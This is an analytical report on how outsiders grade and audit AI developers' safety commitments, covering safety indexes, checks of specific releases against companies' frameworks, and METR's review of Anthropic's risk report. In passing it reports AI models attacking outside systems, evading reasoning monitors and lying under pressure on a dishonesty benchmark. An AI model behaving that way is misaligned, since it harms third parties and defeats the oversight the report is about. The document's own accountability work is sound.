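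The study contains two figures for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The higher one can't be right because, according to the same passage, 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Three companies scored two out of three points and two scored one, for a total of eight points out of 48, or 17%. The 22.9% matches a chart that gives Palantir all three points, although the text lists it among the companies that scored zero. The overall mean rounds to 53% with or without those points.

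The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September (69% against 45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July group's businesses better. That seems likely, since the July text defined the systems it covered by comparison with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon.

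### Points for having nothing to do

The watermarking commitment asked companies to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. Fourteen companies got full marks, but only eight of the 16 make audio or image models. The other eight got all four points, largely through vacuous passes, which are points awarded because a requirement doesn't apply.

The eight companies that do make audio or images averaged 84% on watermarking, still higher than the average for any other commitment, so the industry's published record on watermarking was fairly good. The automatic passes for companies that make no audio or image models distort the overall scores more, because they account for 32 of the 59 points awarded for watermarking. The mean for the other seven commitments is 47%, about six percentage points below the published figure.

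Apple, which makes image tools, received none of the four points. If it made no such tools, it would have received all four, raising its total from 13% to 27%.

On model weights, by contrast, signatories that largely don't develop models got zeros instead of free points. Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models, scored 100% on watermarking and, according to the text, 0% on weights. The difference is defensible, because a company that develops few models may still have some weights to protect. But a reader who sees only Palantir's total of 37% can't tell that four of its 11 points came from the watermarking promise, which hardly applied to it.

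It would be better to mark items that don't apply to a company "not applicable", leave them out of its total, and publish how many there were. Cohere, which builds language models, would then fall from 43% (13 of 30) to 35% (9 of 26). Small companies with few products would often have few items left, so a single point would change their percentages a lot. Each percentage therefore needs to appear with the number of items it is based on.

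Companies legitimately earned some points with little effort. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute set up. Only seven could show that their forum shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government non-public access to their models. A company that joined the consortium and did nothing else got 25% for information sharing.

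### A promise to publish

For most of the White House commitments, a company's publications are only evidence of what it does. At Seoul, companies promised to publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can see when a company has broken its promise by not publishing one.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked the 16 original signatories for its Seoul Commitment Tracker at the deadline on 10 February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, counts four of the ten as partly compliant and six as having fallen short.

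Checking only whether a document exists would miss some large escape clauses. Google's framework of that month said that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Both companies had published something, so a tracker needs to grade content as well as record publication. Unlike the publication record, which anyone can verify, the grades are one organisation's opinion.

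By late 2025 the situation had improved. Of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, ten came from the original signatories and the other two from NVIDIA and Magic, which were not on the first list. The original signatories without a scored framework were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai.

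The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that two of those six, Mistral and Z.ai, had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, more than two years after they signed. The index doesn't cover the other four. It also covers Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which have no framework either but haven't broken a promise, because they never signed.

### Nine companies and seven reviewers

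The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collect evidence for the index under 37 indicators in six domains, which outside experts grade. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and had seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford.

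The reviewers grade each company in a domain from A+ (4.3) to F (0), against absolute standards. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

The Institute accepts more kinds of evidence than Wang and colleagues did. Its staff use investigative journalism, results from outside safety benchmarks, and a survey of companies on matters they rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblower protection. Five of the nine companies answered the survey.

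| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
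| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

"Existential safety" means a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six companies failed it.

The safety frameworks column has a problem similar to the vacuous pass. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, yet both got a D-, partly because reviewers gave some credit for dedicated safety teams. xAI has published a framework and got a D, one step higher. Reviewers thought xAI's document lacked any defined decision-making authority, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They may well have been right, but the small difference means xAI gained little from publishing.

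In the finding that drew the most attention, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel wants companies to treat the pause as a unilateral red line again.

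Anthropic's successive texts support the finding for that company. But the retreat was a poor predictor of its conduct, since the company still paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026.

The survey brings out facts that companies don't volunteer elsewhere, but candid answers can draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when external testing took place relative to its own use of a model, and it said outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". The Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use. Companies that revealed nothing about the timing avoided that criticism. OpenAI still led the risk assessment domain, so the reviewers don't seem to have marked it down much for the disclosure.

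Companies outside the West pose a different problem. Chinese developers must file their algorithms with the state and undergo security assessments before release, and they make fewer voluntary pledges. The Institute added summaries of Chinese law to the grading sheets so that reviewers wouldn't mistake the effects of a different legal system for indifference to safety. Several indicators still reflect Western practices. One tracks reports under the G7's Hiroshima process. The three Chinese companies have no such reports, and for each one the evidence sheet includes a note that the company is not based in a G7 country.

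### Two objections to the index

Mistral came last in the index and objected to its method. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports the company's argument that the index penalises open models. Customers can download Mistral's models, adjust them and add the controls their setting requires. Mistral also saw a danger in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

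This is partly fair. One indicator scores companies on whether they prevent customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is nearly impossible once anyone can download the weights. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all release downloadable models, and they hold four of the bottom five places.

But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in 2024. NVIDIA and G42 also release open models, and both have published frameworks. A framework matters at least as much for an open model, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

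The other objection is about the panel. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that Russell and two other reviewers, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, have significant concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers are open about this, and the Institute's web page for the index quotes Krueger as calling the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

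Some indicators also reflect the Institute's own position. The Institute assesses companies on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and on whether they answered its survey. A company could have excellent safeguards and still disagree with the statement.

Such views probably affect how harsh the grades are more than the order of the companies. Reviewers who think nobody has an adequate plan will give everyone low marks for existential safety, as these reviewers did. The top three are the same as in the White House study, although OpenAI and Anthropic swap places, and the scorers in that study had little room for opinion on most items. This agreement is limited support, because both exercises draw heavily on the same published documents. SaferAI's scores for framework texts can't settle the question either, since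 the Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for that domain.

The Institute could answer the objection by publishing each reviewer's grades, which it keeps confidential. Without them, readers cannot leave out one reviewer and recalculate the scores, or tell whether a 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud comes from one person's half grade. Adding a reviewer who is sceptical of catastrophic risk would also show how much the ranking depends on assumptions the reviewers share.

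### A different kind of openness

Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. It scores companies using 100 yes-or-no indicators, a method that Wang and colleagues borrowed. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it, so they have little to do with promises.

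In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. Companies published least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Some of the fall came about because the researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Measuring how much more secretive the industry became would require comparing only the companies and indicators that appear in both years.

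IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, who took the top six places in the White House study, finished in the middle. IBM got only 53% in that study, and it isn't among the 12 companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored. These results are consistent, since IBM explains in detail how it builds its models, while the Forum's members have much more to publish about dangerous capabilities, partly because they make the models most likely to have them.

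A ranking is evidence only about the principle its questions were written to test. Anyone who cites IBM's 95 as a safety score, or OpenAI's 83% as a transparency score, is using the number for a purpose its makers didn't intend.

### Publication and conduct

All of these scores reward publication, but a company's conduct can be better or worse than what it publishes. The difference is largest where companies have a good reason for secrecy. Suppose 12 of 16 companies guard their model weights well and a third of those publish details. Four companies pass, so the published score is 25%. The score would be the same if only four companies guarded their weights well and all four published details.

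Wang and colleagues gave companies a zero on weight security if they published nothing about it. The Institute left out protections for model weights because companies rarely disclose them. Its grades therefore don't penalize companies for discretion, but they omit one of the most important safeguards. Neither method can be right for every company, and a third category of "not disclosed", separate from a failure, would be more accurate than either.

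Wang and colleagues could check whether companies' published claims were relevant, but not whether they were true. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug-bounty programme as proof that it encourages outsiders to report flaws. It received no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. But if a company published a false description of its insider-threat programme, the method would award the point. The Institute likewise says that it must assume official reports are truthful.

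By using journalism, the Institute catches some of the differences between companies' policies and their conduct. Its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable on paper but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud had whistleblowing records that didn't match their policies. Wang and colleagues' rule against press reports would have excluded this evidence. Their rule treats companies more evenly, since reporters look harder at famous ones, but it also means that a scandal can't lower a company's score.

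A published standard for evidence would help. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet it and whether they were doing it beforehand. Anthropic already has a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such a page saves researchers time and gives them specific claims to test, although the company still chooses what to put on it.

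The scores also can't include what a company has not disclosed. OpenAI had the highest total in the White House study, and it ranked first for risk assessment on the evidence the Institute's reviewers had in June 2026. A month later its agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI then reported to California about three times as many lost-control incidents as it had made public.

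## Checking a model release against the company's own rules

Grades for a whole company average over many documents and months. A single release allows a narrower test, because an outsider can compare the model, and usually its system card, with the rule the company had published by launch day. The Midas Project, which also ran the Seoul tracker, makes such comparisons on a dashboard called Watchtower, where it records changes to companies' safety policies and what it considers violations of them. Gallagher sets out the main cases on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

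### The procedure

1. Find the version of the rule in force on the release date, and copy its exact words.
2. Identify the trigger.
3. Look for evidence that the model met the trigger, starting with the company's own test results.
4. Name the safeguard that the company then owed.
5. Look for that safeguard in the system card and in anything else the company published with the model.
6. Record the company's explanation.
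7. Classify the result as kept, broken, ambiguous or unverifiable.

A result is ambiguous if two reasonable readings of the rule would lead to different results. It is unverifiable if the rule is clear but the evidence is private. If a model never met the rule's trigger, the analyst should record that and leave the result blank rather than count the rule as kept, because the rule never applied.

Companies often paraphrase their rules when they explain themselves. An analyst who copies the original rules before reading the explanation can notice a condition that appears only there.

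### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, was in force at the time. OpenAI did not publish its separate framework for SB 53 until May, so the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document the law required OpenAI to follow.

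The trigger was a "High" rating for cybersecurity. A model gets this rating if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it could not be certain the model had this ability, but it applied the rating as a precaution because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. On one test, a set of simulated networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), compared with 53% for its predecessor. Because OpenAI itself declared the trigger met, outsiders don't have to judge the model's hacking skill.

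If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to secure it against theft, guard against misuse by customers, contribute to better cyberdefence, and have safeguards against misalignment when it uses the model widely inside the company. Misalignment here means that the model works against its developers, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

The system card covers misuse at length, including customer monitoring, identity checks and more than 3,500 hours of red-teamers trying to defeat the safeguards. Its section on misalignment is short and mostly describes work in progress. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document where the company argues that its protections are good enough.

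OpenAI explained the omission in a note in the same section. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the misalignment safeguards were meant to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

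### Testing both readings

Four passages in the framework bear on the dispute.

| Passage | Wording | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity row, safeguards column | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", as described in Appendix C.2, when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company | Not mentioned |
| Cybersecurity row, risk column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass controls could undermine OpenAI's handling of all other risks | Part of the risk |
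| Long-range autonomy row, in a separate table | If a model is High in any tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | Subject of the row |
| Appendix C.2 | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one way to show that the safeguards are sufficient | A way to satisfy the duty |

OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards exist to reduce the risk in the neighbouring column, which describes a model with long-range autonomy. The separate table also links the misalignment report to autonomy. Taken literally, that table's instruction would also require a report for every model rated High in biology, and OpenAI had been releasing such models for months.

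The plain reading still fits the document better. The safeguards column contains other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI's drafters could easily have added autonomy there. Appendix C.2 is an even bigger problem for the company's reading, because it lists lack of autonomy as a way to satisfy the safeguards. If the safeguards applied only to autonomous models, no model subject to them could satisfy them that way, and the entry would have almost no use.

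Several outsiders also preferred the plain reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, ten months before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though it qualifies this with "probably". Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed.

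Autonomy matters on both readings, but the burden of proof differs. On the plain reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy or that some other safeguard was sufficient. The appendix suggests evaluations of long-range autonomy as evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations of this kind and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete command-line tasks. Since OpenAI also considered its monitoring inadequate for a Safeguards Report, it probably broke the rule on this reading.

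Under OpenAI's reading, compliance depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence is mixed. In the system card, OpenAI cited "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation watched the model make progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the problems in an outside test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. OpenAI's spokesperson also told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion from the substitute tests. Without an agreed test for long-range autonomy, compliance under this reading can't be verified.

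OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to hacking and long-range autonomy. It rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule the ability out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it hadn't seen evidence of it. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the framework would have required the safeguards under either reading of its text. The framework doesn't require the same caution in both cases, so this is a criticism of OpenAI's judgement and not another breach.

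The duty applies to "large-scale" internal use, a condition that is also hard to check because the framework does not define the term. OpenAI's monitoring covered all internal use of its Codex coding tools through the standard software, which suggests wide use, but the company gave no numbers.

The best single label for the case is "ambiguous", because OpenAI's reading is weak but not absurd. A good record would also show that the rule was broken under the plain reading and that compliance can't be verified under OpenAI's.

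### The same rule in July

The July attack on Hugging Face tested the rule again. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, the models involved had worked independently for days. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. If he is right about their autonomy, even OpenAI's own reading of the rule required the safeguards. OpenAI told Fortune that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

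Several experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest rating. A model can reach that rating by building working exploits, without human help, for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had met this definition but conceded that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. A model can also reach the rating by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal, and this second definition doesn't mention severity.

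A Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August and was preparing another version of the framework. In September it released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. Whether that release followed the rule depends on which version of the framework was in force that day and whether OpenAI had specified the Critical safeguards by then.

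### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's May framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It describes risk tiers from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI has published no tier for any of its major releases since then: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times this year, and its main complaint is that the company never published an assessment of loss of control.

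The allegation depends on what the framework promises. The relevant sentences in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are weaker than the press coverage suggests.

| Wording | What it requires | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Very little, since OpenAI decides when this applies | Unverifiable |
| "We review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk | An internal review | Unverifiable |
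| OpenAI publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" | Some public account of each assessment | Mostly kept for cyberattacks, doubtful for loss of control |

None of these sentences is a promise to publish a tier number. The framework defines no tiers for manipulation and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It ties mitigations to whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", never to a particular tier, although Forlini writes that OpenAI has committed to different mitigations for each tier. Publishing a tier would therefore inform the public but would not trigger any specific safeguard.

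For cyberattacks, a reader can work out the missing tier. The definition of tier 3 repeats the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so Astra belongs in tier 3.

The Midas Project's complaint is strongest on loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. Tier 2 describes a model that matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by people or systems that read its written reasoning. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. This finding bears directly on the Tier 2 definition, but OpenAI has not published which tier it assigned to Astra.

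OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation, much as it had when it published that document. This reply doesn't answer the complaint. OpenAI designates the newer document as its framework under the California law, so it has to follow that text. OpenAI also didn't say in its reply whether anyone at the company had assigned the tiers. If someone did, OpenAI could easily publish them.

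The framework also makes it harder to find the right version, because OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish a material change. An analyst who checks a release on launch day should look at the changelog again a month later.

### xAI's limit on lying

The clearest breach concerns a limit on how often a model may lie. xAI's Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 set a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a public benchmark, as a criterion for deployment (xAI, 2025). MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

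xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, gives that coding model a rate of 71.9%. xAI released it anyway. It explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, and that the result therefore raised no serious concerns. It also suggested that its safety training had contributed to the high rate, by teaching the model to answer any request without clear harmful intent.

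The rule contains no exception for coding models. xAI also said on the same card that it ran the test because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger in a model that acts on a computer than in one that only talks. xAI could point out that its framework describes thresholds it "may utilize", but the sentence that sets the limit has no such qualification. The result of this check is "broken".

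The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out the breach, and Drew's news article *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* later reported it. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI had broken only a voluntary promise. Anyone checking a newer Grok model needs a later framework, since xAI (2025) issued another that December to comply with SB 53, and xAI (2026) revised it in June.

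Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. (She calls this an honesty rate, but comparing it with the limit makes sense only if it is a dishonesty rate.) A company that can rerun a public benchmark before launch may be able to tune a model to pass it, so a narrow pass is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. The limit was also lenient, since a model could lie on nearly half the questions and still meet it.

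### Google's Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, while the standard Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. An analyst can tell from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, which lists the versions of its framework by date, that version 3.0, from September 2025, was in force. Gallagher quotes the framework as promising evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

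The benchmark score is good evidence that the update met this trigger, but it is not conclusive. The trigger does not define "material" numerically, and some of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than a better underlying model.

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think, a spokesperson answered that the model ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. These are presumably the ones in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the previous November. The spokesperson later added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. At launch, Google published results on reasoning and academic tests in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026).

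A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. If that is accurate, the first explanation was misleading, and the public had used a new model for a week while Google cited tests of the old one. Google may still have kept its rule, since the quoted promise is to conduct evaluations, and the spokesperson said the company had done so. Without the evaluations themselves, the result of this check is "unverifiable".

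### What makes a rule checkable

| Release | Trigger | What the company owed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's own High rating, perhaps with autonomy | Misalignment safeguards, with only illustrative examples | Ambiguous |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release of a covered model | Published details of its risk assessments | Mostly unverifiable |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 50% or more on a public benchmark | Not to deploy | Broken |
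| Deep Think update | A "material" gain in performance | New evaluations | Unverifiable |

A measurable trigger helps most when checking a release against the company's own rules. xAI's limit specified a test, a number and which side of that number the score had to fall on. The test, MASK, is public, so outsiders could repeat the measurement. OpenAI's High rating is less precise but still usable, because the company announces it. Google's "material increase" trigger leaves both the measurement and the decision to Google.

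The next step is to find the version of the framework that was in force when the model was released. After releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI promised to make its narrower reading of the framework explicit in a later version. An analyst who used that later text would find no breach in February.

Rules are most often weak in the safeguards they name. In the appendix to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives examples of misalignment safeguards, such as limiting a model's internet access or having another AI supervise it, but says the list is not definitive. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages, and concluded that it guarantees no mitigation practice. Even if everyone had agreed that the rule was triggered, they could still have argued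 over whether OpenAI had done enough.

Breaches are also easier to prove when a company's rules are precise. xAI has the only clear breach of the four because it published a number, while a company with vaguer rules can release a riskier model without breaking any of them. Ranking companies by proven breaches would therefore be unfair. Watchtower lists violations and policy changes but not releases that passed, so readers can't use it to calculate how often a company keeps its rules.

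### Who settles disputes

The company itself decides whether a model release follows its own rules. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the release decision and also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group that advises on it. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve a dispute over whether a release follows the rules before the model ships.

After a release, a few outsiders have some authority. California's Attorney General can argue in court that a developer broke its statutory framework, and a judge would then have to interpret the text. The European Commission could also examine OpenAI's statutory framework, because OpenAI uses the same document as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code of Practice. Watchdogs and journalists can publish findings but can't impose them. The Midas Project is an advocacy group, so readers should treat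 its labels as allegations and check the wording themselves.

Gallagher proposes borrowing from financial accounting. In the United States, an expert non-profit writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against. She acknowledges policy writer Dean Ball's objection that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. She answers that technical experts could write them under government supervision, an arrangement that doesn't yet exist for AI.

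In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This suggests a smaller remedy that needs no new institution. A company could publish its interpretation of each trigger when it adopts the rule, or at least before it knows its next model's scores.

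## Reviews with access to inside information

Google may well have run the extra safety evaluations that its spokesperson mentioned after the Deep Think release, but nobody outside the company can check because Google didn't publish them. Public documents contain only what a company knew, wrote down and chose to release, so they can't reveal skipped tests, ignored warnings or unnoticed faults. Outsiders can learn about these in three ways.

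| Source | Who decides what outsiders see | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited review | The company, by agreement | An expert opinion on unpublished evidence | The company can limit or end the access |
| Whistleblower report | An employee | Facts that the company would rather hide | One person sees only part of the company |
| Compelled disclosure | An official or a court | Records that the company declined to publish | It is slow and usually follows some harm |

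California got a fuller count of OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents than the public had, but only after the attack on Hugging Face. An employee can speak up much sooner, but at some personal risk, and SB 53's whistleblower clauses cover only some staff. Only reviews that a company invites can be scheduled, so they are the easiest to turn into a regular check.

Preparing for an outside review can also show a company what its own checks missed. In July 2026, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into outsiders' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, and staff noticed this in August only because they were gathering material to share with METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from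 January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### METR's October review

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. It had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

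In October, three METR researchers assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

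That reason is much less reassuring, because a limit on ability disappears as models improve, while good safeguards might still work on a stronger model. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The reviewers also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic might have published much the same report even if its models had been more dangerous, so the report's "low" risk rating is weak evidence on its own.

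Access made the biggest difference in judging how well Anthropic monitors what its models do inside the company. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several embarrassing admissions in the public version, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. But a careful reader of that version would still have overrated the monitoring, and has to rely on METR's judgment of how much.

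### Proposals for compliance reviews

METR was judging an argument about risk. A compliance review has the narrower purpose of checking whether a company does what its safety framework requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study led from GovAI, examines how such reviews could work. It distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk.

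They compared six kinds of reviewer on five criteria, three of which appear below.

| Reviewer | Expertise in AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
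| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates high on both AI and compliance work, so the more ambitious versions of the proposal pair an accounting firm with an evaluation firm or other specialists. Law firms have an unusual advantage because legal privilege can protect what staff tell them, but privilege would also make it easier to keep a bad result secret.

The reviewer could examine organisation charts and public documents, internal reports, how staff carry out procedures (through interviews, for instance), or the technical systems. Each of these costs more and exposes more secrets than the one before, but the first ones can't show much about what the organisation does in practice.

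A reviewer can also grade in three ways. Suppose a company promises to log all critical development work and search the logs for threats. The reviewer could form an opinion on whether the company meets that promise as worded. Or the reviewer could break it into controls, such as "staff can't delete log entries" and "someone answers every alert within a day", and mark each as present or absent. Third, the reviewer could rate how mature the whole process is against a target level. Checking controls gives the clearest answer, though whoever writes the list of controls partly decides what the rule requires.

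Homewood and colleagues end with three review packages. In the most thorough, an accounting firm and outside specialists use every source of information, check detailed controls once a year and publish a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. In the "minimalist" one, an accounting firm reads material about how the company is organised, nobody breaks the framework into controls, and the company announces only that a review took place. That version couldn't detect a skipped test, and the public wouldn't learn whether the company had passed, so it would mostly be useful for publicity.

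Even a thorough reviewer depends on candid staff. Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to hold back because they fear retaliation, think nothing will change, or stand to gain from a launch. Lawyers may also encourage silence, because a review showing that a company knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence. Anonymous surveys and credibly private interviews would help more with fear of retaliation than with legal pressure to stay silent.

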